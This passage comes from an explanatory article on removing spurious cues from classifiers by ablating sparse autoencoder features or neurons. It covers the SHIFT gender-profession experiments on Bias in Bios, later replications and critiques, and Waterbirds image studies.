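| All | 1,000 | 951 | 895 | 1,000 | 690 | 850 |

Removing the unit lowers accuracy by 5.6 points on the familiar set and raises it by 16 points on the new one, although the unit does the same thing in both. In each set, accuracy falls from 98% to 90% on people with the usual gender for their job and rises from 40% to 80% on the others. Only the mix of people differs. If a share q of them have the other gender, then

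change in accuracy = 40q − 8(1 − q) = 48q − 8 points

The change is positive whenever q is above one sixth.

### Professors and nurses

Marks, Rager and colleagues (2025) ran a real version of this test in *Sparse Feature Circuits*. They used Bias in Bios, a collection of about 400,000 biographies labeled with gender and one of 28 professions. Their training data included only male professors and female nurses, a more extreme split than in the invented example, so a classifier could get every training example right from gender alone. The test data had equal numbers of male professors, female professors, male nurses and female nurses.

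The team built one classifier on Pythia-70M and another on Gemma-2-2B, a larger language model. They averaged one layer's activations over all the tokens in a biography and trained a linear classifier on the averages. For Gemma, they picked the layer whose classifier did worst on the balanced test data, to leave the most room for improvement.

They removed sparse autoencoder features instead of neurons. Each feature is a fixed pattern across a layer's neurons, so removing one changes many neurons a little instead of silencing a few completely.

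The procedure, which they call SHIFT, has four steps:

1. Estimate from gradients how much zeroing each feature would affect the classifier on the training biographies, and keep the most influential features. This left 67 features in Pythia and 46 in Gemma.
2. Look at the texts that activate each feature most and the words it promotes, and judge whether it is relevant to the job.
3. Set the irrelevant features to zero.
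4. Optionally, retrain the linear classifier on the same biased biographies, with those features still at zero.

The researchers judged 55 of the Pythia features and 43 of the Gemma features to be irrelevant. For example, they removed a feature that responds to female-related words and promotes "husband" and "née", but kept one that responds to "nurse" and "RN".

The second step needs human judgment because gender is always a helpful cue in the training data, so training accuracy gives no reason to remove it. In a related result, *Training Debiased Subnetworks with Contrastive Weight Pruning* (2022) shows mathematically that when a linear classifier's training data are heavily biased, a low bound on training error does not guarantee low error where the cue is uninformative.

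### Accuracy before and after

Marks and colleagues scored the same answers in two ways. The profession score is ordinary accuracy. The gender score counts "nurse" as correct for every woman and "professor" for every man, so 50% means the answers are unrelated to gender.

Together, the two scores show how well the classifier did on people who match the training pattern (male professors and female nurses) and on people who don't. If m is the accuracy on matching biographies and x the accuracy on mismatched ones, both in percent, then

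profession score = (m + x) / 2

gender score = (m + 100 − x) / 2

Adding and subtracting these gives m = profession + gender − 50 and x = profession − gender + 50. The last two columns of the table use these formulas and are approximate. All figures are percentages.

| Classifier | Profession | Gender | Worst group | Matching | Mismatched |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia, intact | 61.9 | 87.4 | 24.4 | 99 | 25 |
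| Pythia, features removed | 88.5 | 54.0 | 76.0 | 93 | 85 |
| Pythia, features removed, retrained | 93.1 | 52.0 | 89.0 | 95 | 91 |
| Pythia, neurons removed | 75.5 | 73.2 | 41.5 | 99 | 52 |
| Gemma, intact | 67.7 | 81.9 | 18.2 | 100 | 36 |
| Gemma, features removed | 76.0 | 51.5 | 50.0 | 78 | 75 |
| Gemma, features removed, retrained | 95.0 | 52.4 | 92.9 | 97 | 93 |
| Gemma, neurons removed | 65.1 | 84.3 | 5.6 | 99 | 31 |

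Removing the features raised accuracy on the balanced data by 26.6 points in Pythia and 8.3 in Gemma, but lowered accuracy on matching biographies by about 7 points in Pythia and 22 in Gemma. The training data contained only matching biographies, so a researcher who tested the ablation on more data of that kind would have seen only the drop in accuracy.

Part of the damage in Gemma looks like a shifted cut-off. One mismatched group scored 50.0%, but the two mismatched groups averaged about 75%, so the other must have scored about 99%. This gap is what one would expect if the classifier had started choosing one of the two jobs too often. Retraining can correct the cut-off, and it raised accuracy to 95.0%, the same as a classifier trained on balanced data. Retraining can also move weight onto other features, so the gain is not purely an effect of ablation.

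Removing the same number of random features changed every score by less than half a point. This is a fairly weak control because only 12% to 45% of a layer's features in Pythia's autoencoders were active even once in a sample of 512 tokens.

### Features compared with neurons

Marks and colleagues also planned to judge neurons by hand, but gave up because they could interpret almost none of them. In a separate survey, machine-learning researchers rated the interpretability of Pythia's neurons and features from 0 to 100. The neurons most influential in the biography task averaged 36.0, and the most influential features averaged 81.5.

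The team therefore gave neurons an advantage by using the labels of the balanced data to find those that contributed most to predicting gender. They then set the top 55 neurons in Pythia and the top 43 in Gemma to their average values, matching the number of features they had removed from each model. In Pythia, this produced about half the improvement that removing features did. In Gemma, it lowered overall accuracy and reduced the worst group's accuracy from 18.2% to 5.6%. The team's explanation is that the neurons most involved in predicting gender also help to predict the profession.

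Using the same labels to choose features instead of neurons worked much better, giving 88.5% in Pythia and 80.8% in Gemma without retraining. This is good evidence that a few dozen features separated gender from profession better than the same number of neurons in this experiment.

This result is weaker evidence against neurons in general, because the team counted as neurons the individual numbers in the outputs of attention and neuron layers and in the running total that layers add those outputs to. Arora and colleagues showed on verb agreement, including in Gemma-2-2B, that using layer outputs makes neurons look much less efficient. Repeating the biography experiment with the activations inside the neuron layers would be a fairer comparison. The number of neurons removed also matters, since gender information spread thinly over hundreds of them would remain after 55 were removed.

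### Replications and an easier way to remove the cue

Later experiments have reproduced the gains, mostly after retraining. Yin, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Scalable Circuit Learning for Interpreting Large Language Models*, applied SHIFT to Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B. In Gemma-2-9B, removing features raised accuracy from 70.8% to 77.1%, and retraining raised it to 96.0%. The worst group's accuracy rose from 23.4% to 67.9% after removal and to 90.3% after retraining. *Decoding Dark Matter* (2024) reports a further gain of 1.7% in profession accuracy with more specialised autoencoders.

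However, other methods did about as well. Yin and colleagues trained a linear classifier with an L1 penalty on the features of a single layer, then removed the gender-related features it relied on. In Gemma-2-9B, this reached 96.9% after retraining and took about an eighth of the computing time. They also tested a classifier whose only input was how similar each biography was to a list of job-related concepts. It reached 94.7% in the same model without ablation.

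*SHIFT relies on token-level features to de-bias Bias in Bios* argues that the task is too easy to validate the method. Its evidence comes mainly from Pythia-70M. Removing all 55 features gave 88.5% accuracy. Removing only the 10 that come before the model's first layer, which can represent little more than individual words such as "she", gave 85.6%. Removing only the other 45 gave 84%.

Ablating either set alone therefore produced most of the full gain. The later features probably get much of their information from the early ones, so ablating either set would weaken the cue even if the model doesn't have two independent copies of the gender signal.

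An even simpler approach, deleting pronouns and gendered titles from the biographies before training a new classifier, gave 93.7% accuracy overall and 89.2% for the worst group, about the same as SHIFT with retraining. The critique concludes that the dataset is a poor test, not that SHIFT is a bad method. A harder test would use a cue that no list of words can capture, such as whether an answer is correct or merely flatters the user.

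*Disentangling Spurious Correlations* (2026) gives another sign that the task is easy. In its version of the experiment, the link between gender and profession was imperfect in training and completely reversed in testing. Because biographies contain so many words that reveal the profession, the researchers had to mislabel a quarter of the training examples to make gender a competitive cue.

*SAEBench* (2025), a set of tests for comparing autoencoders, turned SHIFT into an automatic score:

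score = (accuracy after removal − biased accuracy) / (unbiased accuracy − biased accuracy)

The biased accuracy is the original classifier's accuracy, and the unbiased accuracy is that of a classifier trained without the misleading cue. On this scale, the original experiment scores 0.86 in Pythia and 0.30 in Gemma before retraining.

In *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, Chanin (2026) advises against using this score to rank autoencoders. At the standard setting, the score fell during training for two of four autoencoders, as if training made them worse. On artificial data with known features, better autoencoders scored lower when many features were removed. So a rise in accuracy shows that an ablation weakened the misleading cue, but not that the removed features represent only gender.

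### Birds and backgrounds

Waterbirds is a similar test for image classifiers. As *Automated Background Swapping for Robustness against Spurious Backgrounds* (2026) explains, its pictures show waterbirds and landbirds pasted onto water or land backgrounds. In most training pictures, the background matches the bird, so a classifier can learn to recognise water instead of waterbirds.

*Spatially Grounded Concept-Based Image Classification* (2025) hid most of the background in 1,000 test images and measured the effect on a trained classifier, without changing its weights.

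| Images | Accuracy, whole image | Accuracy, background hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Landbirds on land | 97.6% | 88.7% |
| Waterbirds on water | 98.2% | 89.3% |
| Landbirds on water | 70.5% | 78.1% |
| Waterbirds on land | 77.0% | 84.1% |
| All | 84.7% | 84.1% |

All four groups changed by 7 to 9 points, but overall accuracy fell by only 0.6 points because the gains and losses nearly cancelled. This experiment removed part of the input, not a unit, so it shows that the classifier uses the background but does not show where in the network the cue is.

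*Hoeffding Concept Bottleneck Models with Applications to Overhead Images* (2026) comes closer to an ablation. It studied classifiers that score named concepts and then use those scores to classify birds. In one of them, removing the background concepts raised accuracy for landbirds on water by 39.7 points, but lowered it by 23.2 points for waterbirds on land, which should also have benefited, and by 53.2 points for waterbirds on water. The classifier apparently began predicting "landbird" too often, much like the shift in Gemma. Retraining on the bird concepts alone raised accuracy in the two worst groups by 10.1 and 6.4 points.

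Partial removal may work better than complete removal. *Single-weight Model Editing for Post-hoc Spurious Correlation Neutralization* (2025) weakened misleading cues by different amounts and improved accuracy for the worst-performing group on Waterbirds. Weakening the cues beyond a certain point lowered worst-group accuracy again because a different group had become the worst.

Other methods work on neurons directly. *NeuronTune* (2025) compares each neuron's activations on correctly and incorrectly classified examples to find neurons that carry a misleading cue, then suppresses them while retraining the last layer. The method combines ablation with retraining, as did the earlier experiment that discarded a ResNet-50's background neurons.

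Joseph, Suresh and colleagues (2025), in *Steering CLIP's vision transformer with sparse autoencoders*, improved performance on Waterbirds by suppressing autoencoder features. They could steer the model's output with about 10% to 15% of its neurons and the same share of autoencoder features. Because the autoencoders have many more features than the model has neurons, this gave them thousands more steerable features than steerable neurons.

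### Two claims that agree on familiar data

Suppose zeroing a unit makes a classifier worse at recognising nurses, and all the nurses in the test data are women. The unit might respond to words about nursing or to words about women. The table shows how zeroing it should change accuracy in each case, assuming the unit is inactive when the words it responds to are absent.

| The unit responds to | Female nurses | Male professors | Female professors | Male nurses |
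|---|---|---|---|---|
| Words about nursing | Falls | No change | No change | Falls |
| Words about women | Falls | No change | Rises | No change |

The biased training data contains only the first two groups, and the two predictions are identical for them. Under either description, the classifier needs the unit to recognise these nurses. Only the last two groups can show which description is right. A rise in accuracy on female professors would confirm that the unit detects women, but someone looking for the same drop in accuracy on new data would call the result a failure to transfer.

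However, a rise in accuracy on mismatched biographies can be misleading by itself. The intact Pythia classifier was right about only 25% of them, so an ablation that reduced it to guessing would raise that figure to 50%, while lowering accuracy on matching biographies to the same level. After the team removed the chosen features, accuracy was about 85% on mismatched biographies and about 93% on matching ones, both well above the 50% expected from guessing.

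Even a large drop in accuracy after ablation doesn't show that a cue is misleading unless the test data separate the cue from the class. *Interpreting Neurons in Deep Vision Networks with Language Models* (2024) removed groups of neurons from a classifier of satellite images. Neurons labelled "fishing" made up 41.65% of one layer, but removing them changed no class's accuracy. Removing neurons labelled "pink" and "purple" reduced accuracy much more, and the study treats these colours as misleading cues for classes such as forest and pasture. The drops show that the classifier uses those neurons, but colour could be legitimate evidence about land in satellite images. Testing that would require images in which the colours are no longer correlated with the types of land.

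The same unit can also be proper evidence for one class and a misleading cue for another. *Spuriosity Rankings* (2022) gives the example of a feature that responds to flowers and is central to recognising daisies but incidental to recognising monarch butterflies. Removing it should make a classifier worse at recognising daisies wherever they appear, but worse at recognising monarchs only in pictures that include flowers.
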